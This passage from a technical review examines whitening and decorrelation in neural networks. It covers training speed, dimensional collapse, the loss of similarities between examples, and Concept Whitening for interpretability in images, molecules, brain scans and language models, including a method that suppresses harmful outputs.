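| Ordinary backpropagation | 54.1% | 12 | 3.7 |
| Decorrelation | 54.8% | 7 | 2.3 |
| Whitening | 55.2% | 7 | 2.3 |

Each pass took 13% longer with decorrelation, but the network needed far fewer passes. With whitening, it matched the 54.1% accuracy of ordinary training in 1.5 hours, which was 59% less time. This is better evidence for a practical speed-up than the DBN results, because the added computation had often cancelled out the gains of earlier whitening layers.

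The accuracy gain is harder to interpret because Dalm and colleagues trained without data augmentation, the random cropping and recolouring that normally keeps a network from memorising its training images. All three versions exceeded 99% accuracy on the training images. Huang and colleagues' conventionally trained ResNet-18 classified about 70% of ImageNet test images correctly, with or without whitening. Decorrelation therefore helped a network that was overfitting heavily, and it might add less to a well-tuned one. The advantage also shrank somewhat in larger networks, particularly when measured in hours. On CIFAR-10, a small three-layer network did best with decorrelation alone, so the benefit of equal variances depends on the task.

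### Dimensional collapse

Decorrelation has had its largest effect on accuracy in self-supervised learning, which trains a network without labels. Without its whitening step, a method like W-MSE can produce the same output for every image, which is called complete collapse. Normalising the variances prevents this but still allows dimensional collapse, in which the outputs vary along only a few directions. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) defines dimensional collapse as redundancy between the dimensions of a representation.

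In *On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning*, Hua, Wang and colleagues (2021) produced both kinds of collapse in one simple set-up. They attached a small network with 128 outputs to a ResNet-18, and training minimised the squared distance between the outputs for two versions of each CIFAR-10 image. They varied only the final normalisation, which had no learned scale or shift. They then discarded the small network and trained a linear classifier on the ResNet's features.

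| Final normalisation | Accuracy | Average standard deviation of the outputs | Average absolute correlation | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.44% | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Batch normalisation | 70.85% | 1.00 | 0.99 | 7.01 |
| ZCA whitening | 84.41% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 39.04 |

With batch normalisation, the 128 outputs were almost copies of one another. Whitening prevented this and raised accuracy by nearly 14 points, even though it also increased the training loss. The classifier used the ResNet's own features, not the whitened outputs. To produce 128 uncorrelated outputs that matched across versions of an image, the ResNet had to keep more information about the image in those features.

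Whitening in fixed groups leaves correlations between the groups, so Hua and colleagues also tried assigning the units to new random groups at every step and returning them to their original positions afterwards. This raised accuracy from 86.32% to 89.50% on CIFAR-10 and from 56.49% to 62.95% on CIFAR-100. The Barlow Twins penalty reached 89.02% and 62.84%. Accuracy also rose with group size, from 85.52% with groups of 16 to 88.75% with groups of 64, but was slightly lower, at 88.29%, with groups of 128. On ImageNet the method reached 65.18%, behind several self-supervised methods of the time that scored between 67% and 69%.

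In a test with batch normalisation, adding a learned scale reduced accuracy from 70.85% to 10%, which is chance level, because the network could shrink its outputs again. Setting ε to 0.1 instead reduced accuracy to 34.47%, because ε lets outputs with very little variance stay small.

Decorrelation penalties also counter dimensional collapse in networks that process graphs. *From Canonical Correlation Analysis to Self-supervised Graph Neural Networks* (2021) uses such a penalty and argues that it keeps the data points from gathering near a line, where a classifier could hardly tell them apart.

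### ZCA at the end of the encoder

Kalapos and Gyires-Tóth (2024), in *Whitening Consistently Improves Self-Supervised Learning*, applied whitening one stage earlier, to the features the classifier takes as input. They added approximate ZCA, computed with IterNorm, to six self-supervised methods and tested each with two encoders on three image datasets. Two of the methods, Barlow Twins and VICReg, already penalise correlation at their final outputs.

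Whitening raised the accuracy of a linear classifier in 30 of the 36 combinations, with a median change of about 0.8 percentage points. All 18 results with a ResNet-18 encoder improved, some by only a few hundredths of a point. The six losses, of up to 3.6 points, all occurred with the other encoder, ConvNeXtV2-Pico, a more recent convolutional network. "Consistently" in the title is therefore a little strong. The largest gain, from 13.84% to 77.74%, came from a run that collapsed without whitening. When the same encoders learned from labels, whitening lowered accuracy in four of six cases. Preventing collapse may explain this difference, because a network that has to tell classes apart can't give every image the same output.

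Kalapos and Gyires-Tóth also measured the features' average absolute correlation, average standard deviation and anisotropy, which is the share of their total squared size that lies along a single direction. Whitening reduced anisotropy for most methods, but its effects on correlation and standard deviation were less clear. Across all the models, lower anisotropy and lower correlation were associated with higher accuracy. The paper describes the measures as "human-interpretable", meaning that a person can understand what each one measures, but none of them tests whether a person can understand the features.

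### How whitening can erase similarities between examples

Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*, showed that whitening a network's inputs can prevent it from generalising at all. Their proof covers networks whose first layer is fully connected.

Let X be a table whose n columns are training examples and whose d rows are input dimensions. The matrix XXᵀ compares the dimensions with each other and, for centred data, is n times the covariance matrix. The matrix K = XᵀX compares the examples. Each of its entries is the dot product of two examples, which is large if they point in similar directions.

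The first layer computes Z = VX, where V holds its weights. If G is the derivative of the loss with respect to Z, a gradient step of size η replaces V by V − ηGXᵀ. Multiplying by X shows what happens to the layer's outputs:

Z ← Z − ηGK.

For a new example x, the output changes in a similar way:

Vx ← Vx − ηG(Xᵀx).

The inputs appear in both updates only as dot products between examples. If the starting weights are random and favour no direction, the starting outputs also depend on the inputs only through these dot products. Later layers receive only the first layer's outputs. Whatever the network learns about the inputs must therefore come from the dot products between examples.

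Whitening removes these similarities when there are no more examples than dimensions. XXᵀ and K have the same non-zero eigenvalues, and whitening sets them all to 1. If n ≤ d and no example is a weighted sum of the others, K has n non-zero eigenvalues, so it becomes the n × n identity matrix. Every example then has length 1 and is at right angles to every other, so two photographs of the same cat are as far apart as a photograph of a cat and one of a lorry. Subtracting the mean first gives every pair the same slightly negative dot product, which also doesn't show which examples are alike.

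Computing the whitening matrix from the training and test examples together makes Xᵀx zero for every test example. Training then never changes the first layer's output for that example, and the prediction carries no information about the correct label. Using only the training examples generally leaves Xᵀx nonzero, so the network can still interpolate between the training examples that a new example resembles. Wadia and colleagues therefore predicted some generalisation in this case, but less than without whitening.

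The experiments agreed with the proof. Fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 input dimensions, performed at chance when the whitening included the test images and the data set had fewer images than dimensions. For handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels, the limit was 276 images because digit images vary in only about 276 directions. Whitening based on the training images alone also gave worse results than no whitening. It harmed a convolutional network too, although the proof doesn't cover that case.

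### Larger data sets and the order of learning

More data reduces the information lost to whitening but doesn't eliminate it. With n > d, the dot products of the raw data depend on nd − d(d − 1)/2 separate numbers, and those of whitened data on at most (n − d)d. The difference is d(d + 1)/2, the number of distinct entries in a covariance matrix, which is about 3% of the total for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Yet Wadia and colleagues still found a 20% performance gap between fully connected networks with and without whitening at their largest data set, so the lost information was evidently useful.

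The order in which a network learns explains part of this. In a linear model, the error along an axis with variance λ shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt), where t is the training time. With variances of 1.8 and 0.2, the model has learned only 23% of what it can along the second axis by the time it has learned 90% along the first. If the first axis carries the signal and the second mostly noise, stopping early keeps the signal and leaves out much of the noise. After whitening, the model learns both at the same rate, which speeds up training but makes early stopping less useful. In these experiments, whitening cut the number of passes needed by up to a factor of 100, but the best test accuracy of the linear models was always lower.

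This is consistent with the gains in self-supervised learning, where whitening is applied to the network's final outputs rather than its inputs. Whitening the outputs prevents the network from giving all images similar outputs, and it leaves intact the similarities between inputs that the network can use and that input whitening removes.

The theorem doesn't directly apply to hidden layers, because its proof assumes fixed inputs and a hidden layer's activations change as the earlier weights learn. But the algebra for K holds for any matrix of activations. If a batch has no more examples than a layer has units, full whitening therefore makes the activation vectors of all its examples orthogonal, regardless of their content.

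### Groups, ε and partial whitening

Whitening in groups keeps much of the information about similarity, because it doesn't force most of the covariances to zero. Each group also has far fewer units than a normal batch has examples, so the examples don't all end up at right angles within a group. Convolutional layers benefit further because every position counts as an example.

The constant ε limits how much whitening amplifies weak directions, and it affects two similar examples in the same way as two correlated units. If two examples of length 1 have a dot product of 0.8, whitening with XXᵀ reduces the cosine of the angle between them from 0.8 to 0, but adding ε = 1 to the diagonal of XXᵀ leaves it at 0.59. A large ε preserves useful similarities at the inputs, but at the output of a self-supervised network it can allow collapse.

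Wadia and colleagues tested partial whitening through the optimiser instead of the data. For linear models, Newton's method, which divides out the curvature of the loss, gives the same predictions as gradient descent on whitened inputs. They trained a convolutional network on 10,240 CIFAR-10 images using blends of a related method and ordinary gradient descent. Every blend needed fewer steps than gradient descent, and some intermediate blends also had a lower test loss. They concluded that regularisation may largely remove the harm from whitening.

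Ahmad suggests decorrelating without equalising the variances, so that weak and possibly noisy signals stay weak. Ahmad offers the point about noise as speculation, and Dalm and colleagues found that whitening slightly outperformed decorrelation alone on ImageNet, which is mild evidence against it. Decorrelation alone need not erase any similarity, because rotating the data onto its principal axes makes the dimensions uncorrelated and leaves every dot product unchanged.

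### Accuracy and single units

Higher accuracy does not show that units have become readable, because the usual tests give the same score for any rotation of the features. A linear classifier can compensate for a rotation by adjusting its weights. Rotation also preserves the distances used in nearest-neighbour tests, the anisotropy of the features and the number of directions in which they vary. It can change the average correlation between features, but for white features this is always zero. A layer with one unit for cats and one for cars would therefore get the same results as a layer whose units represent the sum and difference of those two features.

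The edge filters of Coates and colleagues come closest to evidence about single features, since the edges are recognisable by eye. But the paper shows only a random selection of filters and does not measure how selectively they respond. The filters were also learned by applying clustering or sparse learning to the whitened patches, and those methods themselves influence which filters emerge. In Bell and Sejnowski's experiment, ZCA alone produced filters that compared a pixel with its surroundings, rather than edge filters.

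Dalm and colleagues mention explainable AI as a possible use of decorrelated layers but did not test this use. A test would need to score individual units and compare a whitened network with a batch-normalised one of similar accuracy.

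## Experiments that align whitened axes with labelled concepts

Chen and colleagues built their label-based rotation into a layer called Concept Whitening, which replaces a batch normalisation layer. Most later experiments with labelled concepts build on this layer.

### How the layer learns its axes

The layer first applies approximate ZCA whitening, computed with IterNorm, and then multiplies the result by the transpose of an orthogonal matrix Q:

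z = QᵀW(x − μ).

The columns q₁, q₂, … of Q are the new axes. The user chooses k concepts, such as "aeroplane" and "bed", and supplies example images of each, which can come from a different data set than the network's main task. If mⱼ is the average whitened activation vector over the examples of concept j, training looks for the axes that maximise

q₁ᵀm₁ + q₂ᵀm₂ + … + qₖᵀmₖ, subject to QᵀQ = I.

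Each term is the average output of one axis for examples of its assigned concept. No term penalises an axis for responding to anything else, so only the orthogonality of the axes discourages such responses.

In the earlier layer, the two white units were the difference and the sum of "cat" and "car". Their average outputs are 0.71 and 0.71 over images with cats, half of which also contain a car, and −0.71 and 0.71 over images with cars. These two average vectors are at right angles, so Q rotates the axes by 45 degrees to match them, which gives one unit for cats and one for cars.

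The axes depend on the examples used to align them. If every cat example also contained a car, the best axes under this objective would be 0.894 cat + 0.447 car and 0.894 car − 0.447 cat. Chen and colleagues reduced this problem by cropping each photograph to the object.

Training alternates between two objectives. Most of the time Q stays fixed, and the rest of the network learns its main task by gradient descent. After every 20 batches, the other weights stay fixed and Q takes one step towards the concepts. An ordinary gradient step would leave Q no longer orthogonal and so spoil the whitening. The method therefore uses the Cayley transform:

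Q ← (I + ηA/2)⁻¹(I − ηA/2)Q, where A = GQᵀ − QGᵀ.

G is a running average of the gradient, whose column for concept j is −mⱼ. A search sets the step size η at each update. Transposing A only changes its sign, so the factor in front of Q is a rotation. With two units, the rotation turns the axes by 2 arctan(ηa/2), where a is the size of A's off-diagonal entries.

In a convolutional network, each channel outputs a grid of numbers, but the objective needs one score per image. Chen and colleagues compared the mean of the grid, its maximum, the mean of its positive values, and the mean after max pooling, which replaces each small block with its largest value. At the second layer of a ResNet-18, the maximum was worst at picking out aeroplanes and beds. At the 16th layer, the plain mean was worst for all three concepts they tested. They chose the mean after max pooling, which worked well at both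 layers.

### Results on photographs of scenes

The main experiments used Places365, photographs of 365 kinds of scene, and took the concepts from MS COCO, which labels 80 kinds of object. Chen and colleagues started from trained networks, replaced one batch normalisation layer and trained for one more pass through the data. The table gives the share of scenes classified correctly, averaged over different layer positions and over five runs, each with three randomly chosen concepts.

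| Network | Original | With Concept Whitening |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 53.6% | 53.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 54.5% | 53.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| DenseNet-161 | 55.3% | 55.5% |

All the differences in accuracy are within one percentage point. Going from three concepts to nine lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by less than half a point. But each network had only one aligned layer, with labels for a few of its axes, so these figures do not show how aligning a whole network would affect accuracy.

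Chen and colleagues measured how well three versions of the 16th layer of ResNet-18 separate seven concepts. For each pair of concepts, they divided the average cosine similarity between images of different concepts by the geometric mean of the two within-concept averages. A ratio near 1 means that images of the two concepts are about as similar to each other as images of the same concept.

| Layer | Use of concept labels | Similarity between concepts | Ratio |
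|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | None | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Batch normalisation | Extra loss that trains one unit per concept | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Concept Whitening | Learned rotation | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The averages also imply that similarity within a concept fell from about 0.8 to about 0.14. Whitening moved images of the same concept apart, though less than it did images of different concepts. Wadia and colleagues found a stronger form of this loss of similarity when they whitened inputs.

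A second test measured each axis's AUC, the probability that a random image of the concept scores higher on the axis than a random image of something else. Chance is 0.5. The axes for aeroplane, bed and person had AUCs of 0.818, 0.692 and 0.757 at the second layer, and 0.993, 0.906 and 0.966 at the 16th.

Chen and colleagues then compared Concept Whitening with three ways of finding a concept in an ordinary network, using 14 concepts at eight depths. One method picks the single best channel. The other two, TCAV and IBD, train a linear classifier and use its direction as the concept's direction. Concept Whitening usually scored highest. Part of its lead over TCAV and IBD may come from the test, because their classifiers were trained to distinguish cropped objects from scene photographs but were tested on distinguishing one kind of cropped object from another.

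### What an axis shows at different depths

An axis aligned with a labelled concept may not represent that concept. When Chen and colleagues aligned the second layer of ResNet-18, the images that scored highest for "aeroplane" showed white or grey objects on a blue background. The "bed" axis responded to warm colours, and the "person" axis to dark backgrounds with vertical streaks of light. Two layers cannot recognise an aeroplane, so the axis came to represent the simple property that best predicted one. At the 16th layer, the highest-scoring images did show the labelled objects.

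A photograph of a blue bed ranked higher for "aeroplane" than for "bed" in the early layers, but lower in the later ones. A sunset ranked high for "bed" at the second layer because of its colours, but moved towards "aeroplane" in deeper layers, perhaps because the network uses sky to detect aircraft.

The meaning of an early-layer axis also depended on how its grid of activations was reduced to a single score. With the plain mean, the second-layer "person" axis picked out dense texture instead of dark backgrounds. Chen and colleagues treat such findings as discoveries about what a layer can represent. The findings are useful for that purpose, but a reader who trusted the label "person" at the second layer would misinterpret the axis.

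### Centring, whitening or rotation

Concept Whitening centres and whitens the activations, then uses labels to rotate them. The experiments do not fully separate the effects of these steps, because Chen and colleagues trained neither a network with whitening but no labelled rotation nor one with a labelled rotation after batch normalisation.

Rotating two vectors together does not change the angle between them, so the rotation Q cannot directly lower the similarity ratio from 0.94 to 0.35, at least when it is measured before any max pooling. The extra loss in the middle row of the table, which used labels without whitening, lowered the ratio only to 0.85. Whitening therefore probably caused most of the separation, as Chen and colleagues concluded.

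Centring is harder to rule out. Chen and colleagues describe the outputs of batch normalisation as centred, but these layers normally add a learned shift, which would push all the vectors in a common direction. Cropped objects may also share some difference from whole scenes, and centring on the scenes would not remove it.

The AUC of a single axis does depend on the rotation, and the labels should matter most here. Chen and colleagues tested the best single channel only in an ordinary network, and not in one with a plain whitening layer as a control. Their results therefore cannot show how much the labels added beyond the effect of whitening and normal training.

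### The axes without labels

With seven concepts in a layer of 512 units, 505 axes have no label. The concept objective has no term for these axes, so rotating them among themselves does not change its value. A rotation of 512 units has 130,816 angles, and 127,260 of them (97%) involve only the unlabelled axes. The main task can still influence the unlabelled axes, because rotating the preceding layer's outputs also rotates their ZCA-whitened version. What these axes represent therefore depends on ordinary training and the starting point.

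In a case study on skin lesions, Chen and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognise malignant lesions in 9,058 images, using two concepts, a patient under 20 and a lesion at least 10 mm across. Balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, was 72.26% with Concept Whitening and 71.65% without. They measured how much the network relied on an axis by shuffling its values between images and dividing the new loss by the old one. The ratio was about 1 for the age axis, so the network hardly used it. The size axis was more important than about three quarters of the 512 axes.

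The labels made two axes easier to read, but the network relied most on axis 76, which had no label. In the top ten images for this axis, the regions that affected it most seemed to follow the borders of the lesions. This is plausible because doctors use irregular borders to detect melanoma. Chen and colleagues suggested collecting labels for this concept, but they inferred the axis's meaning from ten images, as one would for a unit in any other network.

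### Other information on the concept axes

A labelled axis can also carry information unrelated to its label. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, call this information leakage. They first demonstrated it in concept bottleneck models, which predict a set of concepts from the input and then predict the answer from those concepts alone.

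One network was trained on data with no 4s or 5s to output the probabilities that a handwritten digit was a 4 or a 5. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only these two probabilities. Since no image showed a 4 or a 5, the probabilities should not have helped, and accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. The probabilities varied with the shape of the digit. The output for "4" had a correlation of −0.72 with the first principal component of the images, and that component alone gave 86% accuracy.

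In another test, Mahinpei and colleagues used meaningless concepts, defined by dividing the space of images at random. With 100 such concepts, the predicted probabilities still gave higher accuracy at telling odd digits from even ones (92%) than the true yes-or-no labels did (78%).

They then tested Concept Whitening on the digits 1 to 6, where the task was to decide whether a digit was less than 4. They aligned two of the whitened layer's eight channels with "is a 1" and "is a 2", left the rest unlabelled, and gave the network no examples for "is a 3". In most runs, only one of the two aligned channels reached an AUC above 0.8. They reported a run in which both exceeded 0.9, so they tested the method at its best.

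Correlations fell, the AUCs rose and the concepts became less similar, so this run passed all the checks that Chen and colleagues had used. Mahinpei and colleagues then trained a small network to predict each of the three concepts from the full grid of a single channel. Its accuracy was over 95% for every concept, whichever channel it used, labelled or not. Always answering "no" would already give about 83%, but the result still shows that every channel carried a good deal of information about every concept.

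A channel can pass the AUC test and still leak because each grid is reduced to one score. In a 3 × 3 grid, a vertical line of ones and a horizontal line of ones have the same mean and the same maximum, so they get the same score, but the next convolution can tell them apart. Whitening does not prevent this, because it removes correlations between channels and leaves the pattern within a channel. Mahinpei and colleagues also point out that uncorrelated channels can still depend on each other.

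Their last finding is that the classifier's weights did not reflect how important each concept was. The concepts "is a 1" and "is a 2" matter equally for the task, but their channels had weights of 0.874 and 0.056. Leakage through the grid cannot be the direct cause, because this classifier received only one averaged number per channel. The six unlabelled channels are a likelier explanation, since the classifier could have used any of them that responded to 2s in place of the "is a 2" channel.

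One remedy is to pass only the scores to later layers. This would remove the information about where things are in the image, so it makes sense only near the end of a network. If the concepts are independent, Mahinpei and colleagues recommend training that minimises the mutual information between units, which measures all forms of dependence. They add that a unit could still encode several concepts. For example, the earlier units cat + car and cat − car are independent if the features are Gaussian, but each encodes both concepts.

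Leakage can be useful when the list of concepts is incomplete. In one of Mahinpei and colleagues' artificial tasks, the answer depended on three independent concepts. A model with units for only two of them reached an AUC of 0.999, although the true labels of those two concepts allow at most 0.875. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) appears, from its title, to defend leakage. However, leakage remains a problem for interpreting single units. Adding a spare unit for the missing concept in the same task did not help, because the unit did not reliably capture that concept.

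Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried to keep such spare units free of concept information by whitening them together with the labelled ones. Their networks controlled teams of robots in a game of tag. An extra loss trained the labelled units directly, so the method needed no matrix Q. Training was often stable only if they stopped IterNorm after a few iterations, which leaves some correlation between units. They did not test how much concept information the spare units still contained.

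### Measuring impurity

Natural concepts are often correlated, which makes leakage hard to measure. An axis for "aeroplane" should predict "sky" to some extent, because the true label does. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, allow for this with an oracle impurity score. They train a small network to predict concept j from the unit or channel for concept i, record the AUC for every pair, and do the same with the true labels in place of the units. If π(units) and π(labels) are the two k × k tables of AUCs, the score is

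2‖π(units) − π(labels)‖ / k,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It is 0 if the units predict other concepts exactly as well as the labels do, and at most 1. If the label "aeroplane" predicts "sky" with an AUC of 0.8, an axis that does the same adds nothing to the score, while an axis with an AUC of 0.95 does.

A second measure, the niche impurity score, is meant to detect information about a concept that is spread over several units. It tests how well the units that correlate little with a concept can predict it, and a score of 0.5 means they can't predict it at all. This is a demanding test for whitened layers, because their units have low correlation by design, which is only weak evidence that they are independent.

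Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues applied both scores to a range of models, including Concept Whitening with full grids and with one number per channel. They concluded that concept labels alone may not be enough to produce pure representations. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) still uses both scores, but *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) describes models that scored well on them even though their concept outputs depended on the wrong part of the image.

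### Images with several concepts

Medical images usually show several concepts at once, which are hard to separate by cropping. Hou, Xu and Chen (2024), in *Concept-Attention Whitening for Interpretable Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, studied such images in two skin datasets, with 12 and 22 clinical concepts. Plain Concept Whitening lowered the AUC for diagnosis from 89.5% to 86.5% on the first dataset and from 80.9% to 79.5% on the second. The method can therefore reduce performance, though the results on Places365 might suggest otherwise.

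Their improved version trains a separate network to locate each concept and uses only that region of the image when it updates Q. This raised the diagnostic AUCs to 88.6% and 80.5%. On the first set, using the whole image instead of the located region lowered the average AUC for detecting concepts from 77.4% to 74.8%. The improvement is consistent with the example of cats photographed with cars, where mixed examples tilt the axes. Hou and colleagues varied only the choice of region, so their experiments do not separate the effect of whitening from that of rotation either.

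Cropping cannot help when the concepts themselves are correlated, because whitened axes are uncorrelated and so cannot match them all. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that full decorrelation may be too strict for pairs such as "aeroplane" and "sky", and suggest grouping related concepts and decorrelating only the groups from each other. Hou and colleagues propose relaxing the requirement that the axes be at right angles. *Hierarchical Semantic Tree Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Classification* (2023) keeps the orthogonal matrix but adds a constraint that preserves the relation between a broad concept and its subtypes.

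### Molecules

Proietti, Ragno and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI in drug discovery*, applied Concept Whitening to graph neural networks that represent a molecule as atoms joined by bonds. They replaced all three normalisation layers of each network with Concept Whitening layers and used five chemical properties per task as concepts, such as having fewer than ten sites that can accept a hydrogen bond. One extra pass of training gave very poor results, so they allowed up to 50 passes.

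The table shows the results for a graph attention network, one of three architectures. The AUC measures how well the network predicts a molecule's behaviour, and the ranges cover five ways of turning a channel into a score. Fidelity is the drop in the predicted probability after hiding the parts of the molecule that a separate explanation tool marks as important. The table gives the fidelity of the best version for each task, with its standard deviation.

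| Task | AUC before | AUC after | Fidelity before | Fidelity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage from blood to brain | 0.89 | 0.89–0.97 | 0.24 ± 0.41 | 0.31 ± 0.38 |
| Blocking an enzyme linked to Alzheimer's | 0.86 | 0.91–0.94 | 0.45 ± 0.45 | 0.45 ± 0.41 |
| Toxicity in clinical trials | 0.84 | 0.88–0.90 | −0.12 ± 0.25 | −0.06 ± 0.12 |
| Blocking HIV | 0.80 | 0.74–0.80 | 0.004 ± 0.009 | 0.02 ± 0.19 |

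With the best way of scoring a channel, the AUC rose on three of the four tasks. This gain cannot be attributed to the concepts, because there was no comparison with a network that had whitening but no labels, and whitening alone may have helped these small networks. The gains in fidelity are tiny compared with their spread. Fidelity also measures whether the marked atoms matter to the prediction, not whether a unit responds to one concept.

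The concepts overlapped by definition. For example, one was the number of nitrogen and oxygen atoms, and another was the number of all atoms other than carbon and hydrogen. Molecules with these two properties remained similar after Concept Whitening, while less related properties moved apart. Proietti and colleagues count this as a success, and it may be one for the representation as a whole. It also means that a molecule with one property tends to activate both axes, so neither axis can be interpreted alone. *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds* (2025) has since applied the same kind of layer to crystals.

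### Language models

Belo, Soares and Guimaraes (2025), in *Keep CALM and Avoid Harmful Content*, adapted the idea to language models that had already finished training. Their method, CALM, whitens the output of the last layer and then looks for directions typical of harmful and harmless answers. It uses singular value decomposition, a relative of PCA, to find K directions for each kind. A matrix Q turns these 2K directions towards the first 2K axes, and a matrix P sets the K harmful axes to zero. The method then reverses the rotation and the whitening:

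x̃ = W⁻¹Q⁻¹PQW(x − μ) + μ.

The labels say only whether an answer is harmful. Nobody names the individual directions in advance.

Belo and colleagues measured perplexity, which is low when a model gives a text high probability. A good intervention should raise perplexity for unsafe answers and leave it unchanged for safe ones. They compared CALM with ProFS, a similar method without whitening, and with a version of CALM that keeps the whitening but removes the harmful directions without fitting Q. The table shows two of their eight models. The last column shows how often the model assigned the unsafe answer a lower perplexity than the safe one.

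| Model and method | Safe answers | Unsafe answers | Unsafe answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, pretrained only | 5.25 | 3.92 | 77.9% |
| ProFS, K = 20 | 10.41 | 9.88 | 58.5% |
| CALM, K = 20 | 10.55 | 12.87 | 44.7% |
| CALM without Q, K = 20 | 38.76 | 34.55 | 61.4% |
| Phi-3, trained to follow instructions | 2.27 | 5.16 | 4.9% |
| ProFS, K = 10 | 5.00 | 32.02 | 2.4% |
| CALM, K = 10 | 2.61 | 9.72 | 2.3% |
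| CALM without Q, K = 10 | 2.81 | 11.69 | 2.1% |

This comes closer than any of the image experiments to separating whitening from rotation, but it does not isolate the effect of aligning axes. Rotating a direction onto an axis, setting that axis to zero and rotating back has the same effect as removing the direction directly, so Q can make a difference only by changing which directions CALM removes. Fitting Q to the harmful and harmless directions together, with all axes at right angles, pushes the harmful axes away from the harmless ones. That probably explains why Q helped Llama so much, though it made almost no difference for Phi-3.

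The evidence that whitening itself helps is mixed. CALM gave the lowest perplexity for safe answers in seven of the eight models, but always with K = 1 or 2, and Belo and colleagues did not try ProFS with fewer than five directions. CALM and ProFS each did better in four models on how often the model preferred the unsafe answer. Another language model judged CALM's answers harmless more often than ProFS's in only 17 of 32 comparisons. In the three smaller Gemma 2 models, removing five or more directions raised perplexity above 150 for both safe and unsafe answers. Belo and colleagues suspect that they had too few examples to estimate the whitening matrix well.

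Belo and colleagues also examined what the axes meant, using a larger Gemma 2 model with five harmful and five harmless directions. They named each axis after reading the ten answers most aligned with it. One axis represented two concepts, as its positive values corresponded to identity theft and its negative values to making bombs. They warn that other directions found this way may also combine two or more concepts.

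## Experiments that decorrelate without concept labels

Aligning axes with concepts requires labelled examples, which most data sets lack. Some researchers claim that decorrelation, alone or combined with another training method, makes a model easier to interpret without such labels. They tested this on a linear classifier of brain scans, an image autoencoder, image classifiers and language models, and each experiment used a different measure of interpretability.

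### Weights in a linear classifier

A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, showed that when inputs are correlated, the weights can mislead about which inputs contain the signal. Suppose one sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and a second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the brain signal exactly, so the best weights are 1 and −1, even though the second sensor records none of that signal.

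The misleading weight can even be the larger one. In another of their examples, two classes have averages of 1.5 and −1.5 on the first channel and 0 on the second. Within each class, the channels have variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The best weights are the inverse of this covariance matrix times the difference between the class averages:

(0.15 × 3, 0.30 × 3) / 0.063 = (7.1, 14.3).

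The second channel gets twice the weight of the first, although it contains no information about the class. Haufe and colleagues recommend multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix to show how strongly each channel reflects the classifier's signal. Here the result is proportional to (1, 0), which correctly singles out the first channel.

Petiton and colleagues tried whitening instead, in the study of psychiatric patients described at the start. Their data came from 861 people for bipolar disorder and 604 for schizophrenia. They applied full ZCA-cor to the grey matter and fluid volumes of each region, but only partial whitening to its left and right halves:

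W_α = αW + (1 − α)I, with α = 0.3.

For two inputs with a correlation of 0.8, this lowers the correlation only to 0.61. The team wanted to keep some of the left–right correlation because it may differ between patients and healthy people.

They then mapped the weights back to the original volumes. If the classifier gives the whitened inputs z = Wx the weights β, the equivalent weights on x are θ = Wᵀβ. Without a penalty on large weights, θ would be the same with or without whitening, because both classifiers can compute the same functions. Whitening matters here because the team used an L2 penalty, which adds the sum of the squared weights to the loss. With fully whitened inputs, that sum is

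βᵀβ = θᵀΣθ,

which is the variance of the classifier's output.

In a simplified case with squared error, two inputs have a correlation of 0.8, and the best weights without a penalty are 1 and 0. An L2 penalty of strength 1 changes them to 0.40 and 0.24, because it spreads weight across correlated inputs. Whitening the inputs before applying the same penalty, then mapping the weights back, gives 0.5 and 0, so the irrelevant input gets no weight.

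The brain data fit this pattern. In the schizophrenia model, the weight of the right pallidum rose from 0.261 to 0.311 as its duplicate, the left pallidum, dropped out of the top seven.

However, whitening can bring back a misleading weight. If both channels in Haufe and colleagues' second example have variance 1, the best weight on the uninformative channel is 0.43 times the weight on the other. An L2 penalty of strength 1 halves this ratio to 0.21, but whitening the inputs first and mapping the weights back returns it to 0.43. Whitening therefore helps when correlated inputs are duplicates, but it can do harm when one input cancels noise in another.

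Clark and colleagues did not map weights back, and they found in a theoretical analysis that whitening without this step only partly solves the problem. In a similar two-channel example, every true whitening method they tried left some weight on the uninformative channel. The only method that removed it was partial regression, which replaces each input with the part that the other inputs cannot predict. But partial regression doesn't decorrelate the inputs. For example, two inputs with a correlation of 0.8 become remainders with a correlation of −0.8. They add that if there are more underlying signals than inputs, whitening has to mix informative signals with uninformative ones.

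Petiton and colleagues judged interpretability by comparing their weights with published meta-analyses, but they did not give the correlations. This comparison tests whether a ranking is medically plausible, which is useful but indirect. These meta-analyses compare patients with healthy people one region at a time, so their results are closer to Haufe and colleagues' corrected weights than to a classifier's weights. A direct comparison with that correction, which requires no whitening, would have been more informative.

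### The latent variables of an autoencoder

Hahn and Choi (2018), in *Disentangling Latent Factors of Variational Auto-Encoder with Whitening*, applied PCA whitening to latent variables, which have no names, unlike the inputs to a linear model. They trained a variational autoencoder with ten latent variables, computed the covariance matrix of those variables over the whole training set, and used it to rotate and rescale them. Because this happens after training and is reversible, the autoencoder reconstructs images exactly as well as before.

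To see what a whitened variable represents, they changed its value, reversed the whitening and decoded the result into an image. With handwritten digits, changing one of the original variables altered both the thickness and shape of a digit, while changing a whitened variable altered only the thickness. With face photographs, they found variables for hair length, background darkness, head angle, smile and hair colour. They judged these pictures by eye, and the paper shows only selected variables.

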